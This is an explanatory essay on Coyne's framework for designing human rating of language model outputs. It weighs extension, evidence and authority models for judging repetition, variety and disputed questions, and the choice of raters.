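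Coyne applies these models to matters such as tone, offensiveness and political controversy, but they also help with repetition. Under the extension model, the designers choose the bracket. They can tell raters to reject duplicates when a user asks for options, and to ignore variety when a user asks once. For returning users, they can decide how much time should pass before an answer is repeated. Coyne favours the extension model for questions of style, partly because companies have a legitimate interest in how their products sound. The extension model is harder to justify when many people receive the same answer, because the effects may reach people who have never used the product.

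OpenAI's InstructGPT researchers said they were training the model to follow their own preferences, and when hiring raters they favoured candidates who agreed with them. A company that hires this way should include repetition in its test. If its researchers judged each test response separately, a candidate who marked down repeats would look unreliable and might not get the job.

Under the evidence model, the best format is the one that most accurately predicts how users will fare. That supports single or paired judgments for people who ask once, set judgments for people who want options, and users' own later reactions for people who return. When many people ask the same thing, raters can report which answer an individual would like, but comparing the model's outputs is a better way to measure how similar they are. Researchers would still need evidence from readers about whether that similarity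 does any harm.

Coyne also warns against treating agreement between raters as a sign of quality when the aim is to learn what a varied population wants. If half of users want five jokes in the same style and half want a mixture, raters should disagree. A developer who discards their verdicts as noise would lose evidence of what users want.

The authority model is most relevant when many people ask about a disputed public question, since one company's choice of answer could influence a whole society. In the other three situations, people can usually say for themselves what they want. Coyne argues that raters could have this authority only if they are a random or representative group and the designers agree to be bound by their judgments. A company can't claim this authority for workers it selected for agreeing with its researchers.

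Even a representative panel's vote depends on the options it is given. If its members are divided between a secular and a religious reply, a majority vote on single replies would send the more popular one to everyone. The same panel might vote overwhelmingly for a model that sometimes gives each reply, or for one that explains both views every time, but it can do so only if those options are on the ballot.

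Coyne recommends separate procedures for separate qualities, instead of one set of raters and instructions for everything. A developer could follow this advice by collecting paired comparisons to measure quality, judgments of whole sets when users ask for options, and reactions from returning users. The developer would still have to decide how much quality to give up for variety. Coyne thinks that when values conflict, the same question comes up again of whether to settle the conflict by the designers' judgment, by evidence or by the authority of a representative group.
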